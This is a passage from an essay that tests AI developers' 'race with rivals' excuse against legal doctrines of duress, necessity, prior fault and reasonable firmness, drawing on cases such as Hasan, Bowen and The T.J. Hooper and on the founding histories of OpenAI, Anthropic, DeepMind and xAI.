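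By this standard, Anthropic has done quite a lot. It has given evaluators access, delayed a model and proposed a law in some detail, but it has not specified the date or terms on which it would pause if others did. OpenAI has stopped some of its training, though in response to its own accidents and not as an offer to anyone. The White House accord gives its six signatories regular meetings where they could discuss further steps, as far as antitrust law allows.

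A sincere effort to coordinate also requires a developer not to undermine the rules it says it needs. A developer that publicly calls for regulation but privately pays lobbyists to weaken it has helped to close its own way out of the race. A developer may still oppose a badly written bill if it proposes another that would slow the race at least as much.

The greater the danger, the harder a developer should try to coordinate. A company that thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should be willing to give up a good deal of money, political goodwill and perhaps some of its lead to get an agreement. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", so asking for rules has already lost him some goodwill in Washington. A failed attempt to get an agreement would remove one reason for rejecting the excuse, but it would not make racing permissible, because the excuse's other conditions would still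 have to be met.

### When the way out favours a worse rival

Developers have a good reply to much of this. The law does not require people to take a way out that is as dangerous as the threat. In *Hudson and Taylor* the judges cited an Australian case in which the court considered whether the defendant could have prevented the threat "with safety to himself". If a careful American company stops and a reckless one takes its place, the public is no safer and may be worse off. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe."

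This is a strong objection to stopping alone, at least if the rival really is worse. It has little force against a joint pause by all the leading developers, because nobody takes over the lead.

A strict American law is a harder case. Suppose a company trains two frontier models a year, and a 90-day wait after each one delays its successor by 90 days. The company would lose about six months a year, which is the entire American lead by Amodei's lower figure. The true loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Still, anyone who proposes such a law needs a plan for China. Amodei's plan includes talks with Beijing and tighter export controls, which would slow Chinese developers too.

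The objection that delaying would let China take the lead hardly applies to delays that are short compared with the developer's lead. An American company nine months ahead of China can test for another month without China overtaking it, and if another American company overtakes it in that time, the United States still has the lead. A developer that has passed up such delays cannot claim that it had no safe way out.

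The lead also changes, and Parekh estimates that it has been growing. The prisoners in *Bailey* had to make an effort to give themselves up once the pressure ended. A developer whose excuse is that China is close behind is under less pressure with each month added to the lead, and should use at least part of that time to slow down.

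## Predicaments that developers helped to create

A developer may be right that it has no safe way out of the race and still be partly to blame for being in it. Lawyers speak of prior fault when a defendant's earlier conduct helped create the predicament he now pleads as a defence. This is a serious problem for AI companies, because some founders started new companies out of fear of the existing developers.

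### The burglar who knew a drug dealer

Aytach Hasan's case, which settled that defendants pleading duress in England need a reasonable belief in the threat, also established the main English rule on prior fault. Hasan used to work for Claire Taeger's escort agency, driving women to clients and acting as a minder. He told the trial court that in 1999 Taeger became involved with Frank Sullivan, a drug dealer with a reputation for violence, who later offered to show Hasan a body in the boot of a car. In January 2000 Sullivan and another man ambushed Hasan outside his home. Sullivan told him to steal the contents of a client's safe, or he and his family would suffer. The other man, who said he had a gun, gave Hasan a knife and drove him to the house. Hasan broke in but could neither open the safe nor move it.

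According to the House of Lords judgment, the trial judge asked the jury whether Hasan had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew threats were likely. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to nine years in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the judge had not asked the jury whether Hasan foresaw pressure to commit the type of crime he was on trial for.

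In 2005 the Lords restored it. Lord Bingham's rule, which e-lawresources' *R v Hasan [2005] 2 WLR 709 House of Lords* quotes, denies the defence of duress to anyone who voluntarily associates with criminals when he "knows or ought reasonably to know" that they may compel him. He need not foresee what they will make him do. The rule covers a person who "becomes or remains" associated with them, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 15 Interactive key cases* puts it, so someone who joined innocently loses the defence if he stays once the danger is plain. Baroness Hale agreed with the result but worried about people, such as abused wives, who get close to a violent person for quite different reasons.

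The rule does not literally apply to AI companies, because their rivals do not threaten their staff with violence. In New Law Journal's *R v Ali* (2008), Lord Justice Dyson says that the rule depends on the foreseeable risk of violent compulsion, not on the threatener's line of business. But the reason for the rule carries over fairly well, since people who can foresee pressure should not choose to expose themselves to it and then use it as an excuse.

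### How the Model Penal Code grades fault

The *Model Penal Code* treats prior fault more harshly in duress than in necessity. Under section 2.09(2), which Hawaii copied in its statute *Duress*, defendants lose the defence completely if they recklessly put themselves where duress was probable. Negligent defendants lose it only for crimes that require no more than negligence. Under section 3.02(2), on necessity, even reckless defendants lose the defence only for crimes that require no more than recklessness.

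Suppose a founder recklessly starts a race, and her company later releases a half-tested model that kills people. Her recklessness in starting the race would rule out a duress defense to any charge. It would also rule out a necessity defense to manslaughter, but not to intentional killing.

It is unclear what a developer must have been reckless about to lose the defence. She might have foreseen competition but not a race, or a race but not one run without proper tests. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, criticises section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code for leaving this open. He also points out that the section mentions recklessness and negligence but not intention, so someone who created an emergency on purpose might keep a defence that a careless person would lose.

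### Argentina's crisis

States face a stricter rule. Under Article 25(2)(b) of the articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity." The rule does not mention fault, although the United Nations commentary requires the contribution to be substantial. In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice said that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved the peril, because Hungary had helped to bring the peril about.

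Arbitrators disagreed about this bar after Argentina's economy collapsed. In the 1990s Argentina had attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising tariffs calculated in dollars. In the crisis of 2001 and 2002 it converted the tariffs to pesos and froze them. Two American energy companies, CMS and LG&E, brought claims against Argentina under the same investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity in both cases.

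The CMS tribunal rejected the plea in 2005 and awarded CMS about $133 million. It found that government policies had contributed significantly to the crisis, even though outside shocks had made it worse.

The LG&E tribunal reached the opposite conclusion the next year, although one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals. Its award, from the World Bank's arbitration centre ICSID, describes a country close to anarchy, with unemployment near 25%, almost half the population in poverty, and riots in which tens of people died. The tribunal excused Argentina for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. It relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty, but thought that the general law of necessity supported the same result. It said the companies had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis.

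Martinez (2012), in *Understanding the Debate Over Necessity*, identifies four tribunals that heard claims from gas investors and interpreted the necessity defence in significantly different ways. The CMS and LG&E tribunals differed partly over which side had the burden of proof. A state that must prove it did not contribute to the crisis will usually lose, because nearly every national crisis has some domestic cause, but it has a fair chance if the other side must prove that it did.

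The United States would do badly under the CMS approach if it pleaded the AI race as an emergency. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and American companies have led the field throughout. Since 2017, China has had a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it would also struggle to deny contributing to the race. Under the LG&E approach, a country harmed by American AI would have to show that American policy, and not just private companies or China, had made a substantial difference to the race, which would be hard to prove even if true.

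### The fire and the firebreak

Robinson's main example is a camper whose faulty exhaust starts a forest fire that threatens a town. The camper burns a field to stop the fire. Colorado's statute would deny him a defence because he helped cause the emergency, even if he was blameless. Robinson thinks this is a mistake, since society wants the field burned, whoever started the fire. If the camper had no right to burn it, a farmer who cared more about his crops than about the town could lawfully stop him. A stranger burning the same field beside him would be justified, but the camper would not.

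Robinson would let the camper keep his defence for burning the field but would judge him separately for starting the fire. His liability depends on what he knew or intended when he started it. If he knew that his exhaust might start a fire that somebody would have to fight by burning the field, he is liable for recklessly destroying the field. If he started the fire as a pretext for burning an enemy's field, he is liable for destroying it intentionally. Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks that no theoretical problem remains once we judge people separately at each moment they act, so that a blameless act does not cancel an earlier reckless one.

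According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most theorists take roughly this approach, while the law mostly denies the defence. DeGirolami (2009) argues for denying it to people who created the emergency purposely, knowingly or recklessly.

Some courts have let earlier fault go unpunished. In *Fain v. Commonwealth*, an 1879 Kentucky case, a man who had gone to sleep with a gun in the public room of a hotel shot and killed another man. He claimed that a sleep disorder made him violent when anyone woke him. The judges thought such recklessness deserved some punishment, but they knew of no law that allowed it if he was unconscious when he fired.

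Prior fault might remove a defence, leave it intact, or move the blame to the earlier act. In a variation on the worked example, the careful developer's rival originally worked alone, took its time and ran a 12% risk of catastrophe. The developer's arrival starts a race, which raises the total risk to 15%. If the developer then left, the rival would keep hurrying out of habit, and the risk would be 20%. Staying in the race is therefore five percentage points safer than leaving, even though founding the company raised the risk to everyone by three points.

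If the founders' prior fault removes the defence, the developer has to leave the race, and the public's risk rises by five percentage points because of what the founders did. If the defence survives, the founders are not held responsible for the three points of risk they added, which amount to 240 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Robinson's approach lets the developer keep racing but holds the founders responsible for those three points, provided that they foresaw the effect or should have. That seems right for a justification, because the public should not have to bear a greater risk so that the founders can be punished.

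An excuse is different, because refusing to excuse a chief executive does not oblige her company to do anything more dangerous. Robinson would still treat excuses the same way, arguing that if a person could not help what he did, earlier fault cannot change that. This is convincing for a sleepwalker or a man at gunpoint, but less so for a company whose leaders have months to think about each new model. For them, the stricter rule in *Hasan* seems fair.

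Unlike a firebreak, which deprives the fire of fuel, a better model from the careful developer gives its rival another reason to hurry. Each launch therefore helps to create the predicament that the developer will cite to excuse the next one. On Robinson's approach, the developer has to defend every launch by what it knew at the time, and it now knows much more about races than its founders did.

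### How fear of one developer led to the next

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". They and several others launched OpenAI that December. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made this email public, along with one that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, sent him in 2017. They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", but told Musk that the control he wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too.

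Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, registered his own company, xAI, in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When he introduced xAI publicly in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He had also invested in DeepMind, so he helped to fund or found three of these four companies.

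The fear is clearest in the founding of OpenAI. Amodei's account of founding Anthropic is mostly about setting an example for the industry. But all four companies had founders who thought AI was dangerous, and each new company gave the others another rival to cite as a reason for racing.

The newcomers probably did speed up AI development. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but had not released it widely. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within five months the company had merged its two main AI laboratories. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, said in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance." Developers who set out to provoke a competitor are in a poor position to complain about how fast it moves.

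OpenAI's 2018 Charter expressed concern that the last stages of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." A court applying *Hasan* by analogy would not need to ask whether the company ought to have foreseen the risk of a race, because the Charter shows that it did.

### Amodei's admission and his defence

In November 2026 Amodei said that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence on safety but also speeds up the field, which he called "a real tension" in the company's strategy. He said that Anthropic had spent six years trying to manage this tension, had surely made many mistakes, and had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead. He thinks its record validates the strategy overall.

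His defence begins with the argument that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, so he rejects comparing it to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He also says that Anthropic influences its competitors through hiring. When candidates accept a job there because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of them have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

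This mechanism is plausible, but it would be unfair to treat Amodei's acknowledgment of the risk of speeding up the field as a confession of recklessness. Taking that risk was reckless only if it was unjustifiable, which depends on what a careful founder could reasonably have expected in 2021. OpenAI and DeepMind were already well ahead by then, and one more laboratory might have seemed unlikely to change the pace much.

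But that argument is weaker for Anthropic's decisions in 2026, when it may be the leader. Stories about recruitment show that competitors copied some practices, but they don't show that the benefit outweighed the months by which Anthropic sped up AI progress. Amodei is also judging his own company's record. Outsiders could test the claim better by listing the safety practices that spread from Anthropic, estimating when competitors would have adopted them anyway, and comparing the gain with an estimate of how much sooner dangerous models arrived. Both estimates would be rough, but they are needed because the strategy depends on how they compare.

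### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety policies allow them in advance to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a risky system without similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

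In a similar footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, arguing that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace.

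OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its clause may not last. But a company that says in public when it will relax its safeguards is easier to hold to account than one that relaxes them quietly. The condition that overall risk must not rise is also sensible, if the company applies it honestly.

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's lapse allowed the least careful company to set the minimum standard for everyone else. They also made no exception for lapses that the company invoking them had provoked. OpenAI might rush out a model, Google might skip tests to catch up, and OpenAI might then cite Google's lapse as a reason to relax its own safeguards. A rule like Article 25(2)(b) would prevent this by barring a company from relying on a rival's lapse to which it had substantially contributed. An outside evaluator would decide whether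 it had.

### Founders, late entrants, employees and governments

A founder has the weakest claim to an excuse. She chose to enter the race, usually after thinking hard about the dangers, and nobody would have harmed her if she had done something else.

A late entrant did less to start the race but knew more about it. When Musk presented xAI in July 2023, anyone could see that the leading companies were rushing. On Robinson's approach, xAI's founders are responsible only for the speed and danger they added. Under *Hasan*, arriving late does not help them at all, because the rule depends on what a person could foresee when joining, and they could foresee nearly everything.

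An engineer's position depends a good deal on when she joined. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016, when it was a small non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research, could reasonably have failed to predict today's pressure, but someone who joins in December 2026 has no such excuse. The engineer who joined in 2016 has still had years to leave, so the phrase "becomes or remains" covers her too. Baroness Hale's worry is relevant here, since people stay in bad situations for reasons that deserve sympathy. An engineer whose sick child depends on the company's health insurance deserves more sympathy than one with several million dollars in shares.

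Governments did not found these companies, but they can speed up the race through what they fund, buy and say. A president who inherits a race is not personally to blame for it, but under Article 25 the contribution is the state's, and the CMS tribunal counted the policies of several Argentine governments together. This is harsh on the new president but fair to other countries, which would otherwise lose their claims whenever a new government was elected.

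### Shared causes and good intentions

No developer created the race alone. Cheaper chips, published research and investors' money would probably have produced some kind of race without OpenAI or Anthropic. This limits how much each developer has to answer for, but it does not restore the excuse. Hasan lost his defence because he kept associating with Sullivan, whose violence he could foresee, even though he had not made Sullivan violent. Similarly, a camper whose fire joins another is still responsible for his own, even if it is hard to tell which fire burned which house.

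The better objection is that some founders and employees joined to make AI safer. Robinson describes a man who deliberately goes to criminals holding his relative hostage, knowing that they may coerce him, and is forced to commit a robbery. He meant to put himself in their power but not to rob anyone, and Robinson thinks that barring his defence would punish him out of proportion to his fault. Similarly, a researcher who joined Anthropic to study how models deceive people has not recklessly exposed herself to pressure to skip tests, even if she knew it was possible.

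A good motive is not enough, though. In another of Robinson's examples, an epileptic fails to take his medicine and injures two people during a seizure in a lift. He may be to blame for taking no precautions, even though he is not to blame for the seizure itself. A founder who expects competition to corrupt her company's judgement should likewise take precautions against it.

OpenAI's founders took precautions. They set it up as a non-profit, and when it needed investors in 2019, it capped investors' returns. It removed the cap in 2025, although the non-profit kept control. Anthropic gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its board. If the trust's appointees vote to delay a model that investors badly want, that will be good evidence that Anthropic's founders entered the race prepared to resist competitive pressure.

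## What a person of reasonable firmness would do in a lab leader's place

Even a leader who entered the race blamelessly has to resist some of its pressure. If a chief executive skips safety tests because a rival is about to launch, the law's standard of reasonable firmness would require her to show that an ordinary person in her place might have skipped them too.

### What counts as the situation

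In *Regina v Graham (Paul)*, Graham had helped his lover, King, to kill Graham's wife, and said he was afraid of King. Lord Lane set out two questions for a jury considering duress. Did the defendant act because he reasonably believed that King would otherwise kill or seriously injure him? If so, would "a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the characteristics of the defendant" have resisted? Lord Lane reasoned that because the law required ordinary self-control of people who were provoked, it should require ordinary steadfastness of people who were threatened. Drink or drugs that weakened someone's resolve did not lower the standard.

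In *R v Bowen* (1996), the Court of Appeal considered which of a defendant's characteristics a jury may take into account when deciding how a person of reasonable firmness would have responded to a threat. Cecil Bowen, a taxi driver, had obtained about £20,000 of credit on electrical goods in some forty visits to shops. He said two men in a pub had threatened to petrol-bomb him and his family unless he got the goods for them. A psychologist put his IQ at 68 and found him abnormally suggestible. The judges said a jury may consider age, pregnancy, serious physical disability, a recognised psychiatric condition and possibly sex, because people in these groups may be less able to resist threats. They excluded timidity and suggestibility, since a person of reasonable firmness cannot also be unusually easy to frighten. They also excluded Bowen's low IQ, which they did not think made him any less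 brave, and dismissed his appeal.

Duress excuses a crime only if the threat caused it, so a defendant who acted out of greed does not have this defence. Bowen had told the police that he sold the goods to make a "quick buck", and a jury that believed this was his real reason would not have needed to ask how a person of reasonable firmness would have behaved.

By the same rules, a jury could consider what a chief executive knew about her rivals, how long she had to decide and whether she was seriously ill, but not that she hates losing or is unusually frightened of China. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon, after resigning from Anthropic, described an impression of "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, leaders who share that paranoia are easier to frighten than they should be, and under *Bowen* that would not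 help their defence.

### Why duress excuses anyone

Under Lord Lane's test, duress excuses a person only if someone of reasonable firmness would have done the same. He also wrote that in duress one person's words or actions "break the will of another," which is how many people think of it, but that description does not fit his test. If a broken will were enough, timid people would have the best excuse, because their wills break most easily.

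Another theory is that people under duress had no fair chance to obey the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it unjust to punish people who lacked that chance or the capacity to obey. This explains why we sympathise with someone who has a gun to her head. But it doesn't explain why the judges disregarded Bowen's suggestibility, because if he was too suggestible to resist, he had no fair chance either.

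Gardner argues in *The Gist of Excuses* that people who have an excuse lived up to what others were entitled to expect of them. He calls this view broadly Aristotelian. Aristotle thought that we pardon people who give way to pressure no human could endure, but that there may be some things a person should die rather than do.

Gardner's main example is a young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. When a driver reaches for her papers, the soldier thinks she is going for a gun, panics and shoots her dead. Gardner rejects the defence that he was as calm as he was capable of being, because a soldier should have been capable of more. A new recruit may face a lower standard than his sergeant, but only because the role changes with rank and training.

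Gardner's theory is harsh on people who cannot do any better, and Hart's worry about punishing them seems reasonable, but few chief executives are in that position. Suppose a founder cannot bear to watch a rival launch first. If duress excuses people because their will is broken, she may have an excuse. On Gardner's view, she has shown that she is unfit to run an AI company, and most people would probably agree.

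Gardner also points out that people who act because they expect to be excused lose the excuse. To be excused for duress, someone must have given in because of the threat, and if she also gave in because she expected a court to let her off, the threat alone was not enough to move her. Similarly, if a board approves an early launch partly because it thinks nobody will blame it when every rival is hurrying, it can't plead pressure from those rivals as an excuse.

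### Roles that raise the standard

The excuse for people escaping danger in section 35 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) does not cover those whom the circumstances required to accept the danger, such as people who caused it or who were in a special legal relationship. German lawyers usually take the second group to include soldiers, police officers and firefighters. A court may reduce the sentence of somebody who caused the danger, but not of somebody whose special relationship obliged her to face it.

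A hotel guest who pushes another guest off a ladder to escape a fire might have an excuse, while a firefighter who did the same would not. On the usual view, though, even a firefighter does not have to accept certain death.

An AI company's chief executive is not in a special legal relationship of this kind. No statute requires her to face danger for the public, and her formal duties are mostly to her company. But the moral reasons for expecting more of a firefighter apply fairly well to her. She sought the job, it may have made her very rich, and she may have said publicly that she took it because she would be more careful than others. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company, and recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

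A bodyguard who was hired because he promised to stay calm under fire can hardly ask his client to judge him as an ordinary passer-by if he runs away. Similarly, a lab leader who asks for the public's trust on the grounds that she is unusually careful can hardly ask to be judged as an ordinary person if she gives in to competitive pressure. Her role also demands less of her than the bodyguard's does of him, since she might lose money and status by holding firm but is unlikely to lose her life.

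She might answer that a good soldier stays at his post, and that firmness in her case means staying in the race. OpenAI's Pachocki makes a similar point in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He recalls that around 2017 OpenAI decided it could stay at the frontier and influence how AI turned out only by training on far more computing power. The strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend itself against other AI.

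That is a good reason for a careful company to keep working, but it does not justify working less carefully. A company that drops its precautions to keep pace fails at the job it stayed to do, like a border guard who waves every car through to keep the queue moving.

### What people did in September 2026

Coxon's resignation shows some of what people in the industry can give up. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. According to Mills, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry.

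The sacrifice was real, but it probably did not ruin him, because he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job at Anthropic. It took some courage to say publicly that his employer has no plan for its most important problem. He also has a better reason to stay than most of his colleagues, because his work is meant to make AI safer and the company might have replaced him with someone less worried. That reason would not apply to a colleague whose work mainly makes the models more powerful.

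Pachocki published his warning on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. He wrote that the need for defences must not "become an excuse for recklessness", and that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed." A company that promises this cannot easily claim that no company can hold back alone. OpenAI paused its training later that month, but only after an accident.

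But Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the same day OpenAI reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Pachocki could therefore warn about the race while OpenAI stayed in it. Speaking out is a fairly easy way to be firm, and a leader who will not do even that has a weak claim to have been as firm as anyone could ask.

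Three people cannot show what an ordinary person would do, and thousands of their colleagues carried on as before. Requiring everyone to resign would also be unfair, because reasonable firmness falls short of heroism. But the legal standard is what we may fairly expect of people, which can be more than most of them do. Even Erdemović refused the order to kill a second group of prisoners, which took much more courage than refusing to launch a half-tested model would.

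The firmness we can reasonably expect of a person also depends on what they can control. Coxon could not slow Anthropic down, so his choice was mostly between staying and leaving, much as Rotblat's was at Los Alamos. But a chief executive can restore a testing schedule or postpone a launch, and resigning might even be the worse choice for her if her successor would go faster.

### Whether common practice sets the standard

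A leader might say that she was as careful as everyone else in the industry. American judges considered this kind of argument in a case about two tugboats, whose facts Petersen summarises in *The T.J. Hooper*. The tugs were towing two barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a storm off New Jersey sank the barges. Neither tug had a reliable radio. Four other tugs in the area did, and their crews heard the storm warnings and sheltered in the Delaware harbour.

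In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug operator liable for not supplying radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand accepted that a trade's customary precautions are usually reasonable. But he thought that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

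The reason for this rule is even stronger in a race. Suppose that five developers each test their models for six weeks. One cuts its testing to four weeks, the others follow, and by the end of the year all five test for two. If custom set the standard, each developer could then claim that two weeks was reasonable, even though it had helped to lower the standard and the models had become more dangerous.

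*The T.J. Hooper* was about negligence, not duress, and a radio was cheap and anyone could buy one. No developer can buy a solution to alignment, so it would be unreasonable to demand one as a precaution. But developers can already test for longer or give outside evaluators access. These precautions may reduce a company's lead, but the four tugs that took shelter also lost time to any tug that sailed on.

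Courts sometimes give more weight to custom. In English medical negligence cases, doctors have usually had a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as they did. AI leaders might ask for similar treatment, since outsiders know much less about their work than they do. But doctors can usually point to long experience with a treatment, and since a 1997 House of Lords decision, judges have been able to reject a medical practice that does not stand up to logical analysis. Racing would have trouble passing that test, since some of the industry's own experts, such as Pachocki, call racing ahead at all costs absurd.

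### Whether a company can be firm

In a paper on emotional excuses, Gardner distinguishes two views of fear as an excuse, which other writers have called "mechanistic" and "evaluative". Roughly, on the mechanistic view fear excuses people because it drives them to act, and on the evaluative view it excuses them because it was reasonable. Companies make most of the decisions in the race, and a company feels no fear, so it would have trouble claiming the excuse on either view.

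A company claiming duress could try to rely on its chief executive's fear. Courts often attribute senior managers' knowledge and intentions to their company. But they do this to hold companies responsible, and it would be odd to do the same to excuse one. Companies also have boards, lawyers and auditors partly so that one frightened person does not decide everything.

A company can be firm in a looser sense. We call a hospital careful if its staff follow good procedures, and we could call a developer firm if it kept to its testing schedule after a rival's launch. If such a developer released a model that hurt people anyway, it might well deserve less blame, but its defence would be that it took reasonable care, not that it acted under duress. A company that dropped its tests cannot claim reasonable care, or the sympathy we feel for a terrified person.

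### The case for leniency

Some lab leaders may deserve sympathy. A chief executive might hurry because she thinks China would use AI to dominate her country, and the Treasury Secretary has told her that America can't pause. Even if she is wrong, she is acting out of loyalty to other people, and most of us judge that less severely than greed.

Her motives may be mixed, though, and she may not know which matters most. It would help to look at what she does when patriotism and profit conflict. If she mainly fears China, she should be fairly relaxed when another careful American company overtakes hers, and willing to share her safety research with it. If she cuts her testing to beat that company to a launch, fear of China is probably not her main reason.

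Leaders can also say that nobody has faced this choice before. Gardner's theory partly supports this excuse, because he expects less of a soldier who has not finished training, and nobody has trained to run a company that might build superintelligence. He also thinks the law often has to settle what a role requires, as it has for drivers and company directors. Until it does that for AI leaders, reasonable people will disagree about how much pressure those leaders should withstand.

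That is a reason to forgive a leader who chose the wrong safety test or misjudged a danger that nobody had seen before. It is a weaker excuse for skipping a test that her staff had asked for, because she had good reason to know the test was needed.

The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) offers a useful compromise in Article 18, which covers immediate danger to life, freedom, property and other interests of high value. Someone who acts to protect such an interest commits no offence if they could not reasonably have been expected to give it up, and receives a reduced penalty if they could. A leader who raced to protect her company's market share could reasonably have been expected to give it up, so at most she would deserve a little less blame. One who honestly feared for her country's freedom would have a better claim to leniency if the danger was immediate and she had no other way to avert it.

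## Race rhetoric as rationalization

A lab leader who honestly fears for her country may deserve some leniency, but many critics doubt that fear drives her. They suspect that people build AI for money, prestige or the pleasure of the work, and that talking about rivals lets them do it with a clear conscience. Criminologists have studied this kind of self-justification for about seventy years, mostly by asking teenagers and prisoners to explain what they did.

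### How people clear their consciences

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that young delinquents seem to accept most of ordinary morality, since many feel guilty when caught, admire honest people and have rules about whom they may rob. They were arguing against a common theory of the 1950s, which held that delinquents lived by an upside-down morality in which stealing and fighting were admirable.

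To explain why delinquents break rules they accept, Sykes and Matza started from the fact that most rules have exceptions. Criminal law itself makes exceptions for compulsion and necessity. Delinquents, they argued, stretch such defences to cover acts that neither the courts nor most other people would excuse. They called these stretched defences techniques of neutralization, and described five:

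1. Denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it"). Delinquents blame bad company or a slum childhood, and think of themselves as billiard balls that outside forces push around.
2. Denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody"). Stealing a car becomes borrowing it.
3. Denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them"). A victim who is absent or unknown is also easier to forget.
4. Condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me"). The police are corrupt, and teachers have favourites.
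5. Appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself"). Friends or the gang come before the law.

Other researchers have added many more neutralization techniques. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) collected 1,251 examples in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* and sorted them into 60 types. Three of the additions fit the AI race fairly well. W. William Minor's defence of necessity is the claim that one had no acceptable alternative. Carl Klockars's metaphor of the ledger treats good deeds as credit against bad ones. The third is the claim that everyone does it.

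Kaptein and van Helvoort also list the argument that if one doesn't do something, someone else will, and in a worse way. This is almost exactly the appeal to rivals. Their sources for it include Ken Levi's 1981 study of a hired killer.

### Matching the techniques to the race

Bessent's "We can't pause" sounds like a denial of responsibility, because it makes the pace of American AI depend on the Chinese. It fits that description only loosely, since he went on to give a reason for choosing to race, which was what would happen if China pulled ahead. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as writing that "the world is locked in a deadly race". This also sounds helpless, but Gao was asking companies to slow down together, so he was not excusing the race.

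Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead resembles what Sykes and Matza called an appeal to higher loyalties. They described boys who put their gang ahead of society, and an American who puts his country ahead of humanity does something similar. But Amodei says a Chinese lead would endanger the whole world, so he is at least claiming loyalty to everyone.

Denial of injury fits AI companies badly, because many of their leaders say that the injury could be enormous. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching programme, Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would probably destroy the world, but added that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He was not playing down the harm, as a shoplifter does by saying that the shop can afford the loss. His remark is closer to denial of the victim, in the sense that the victims are too abstract to think about. Mark Zuckerberg came nearer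 to denying the injury when he complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", although if he simply thinks that the danger is small, he has no guilt to neutralize.

Sacks condemned the condemners when he wrote, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic" (quoted in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026)). He may be right about the motives, but a slowdown could still be wise. Critics who dismiss the appeal to rivals as a rationalization also risk judging an argument by the motives of those who make it.

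Pachocki explained that OpenAI was working on self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, which matches Minor's defence of necessity. Despite its name, this defence is closer to duress of circumstances than to legal necessity, because it rests on having no other option rather than on choosing the lesser evil. But OpenAI had set itself the goal of staying at the frontier. In Pachocki's favour, he also warned against recklessness.

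Klockars took his ledger metaphor from a dealer in stolen goods who thought his generosity made up for his crimes. Amodei draws up a similar ledger when he admits that Anthropic has sped up the field but argues that its influence on safety has been worth it. But better safety practices might reduce the danger that a race creates, whereas a dealer's gifts to charity do nothing to reduce burglary. Amodei's ledger is therefore also an ordinary argument about harms and benefits, which evidence could support or refute.

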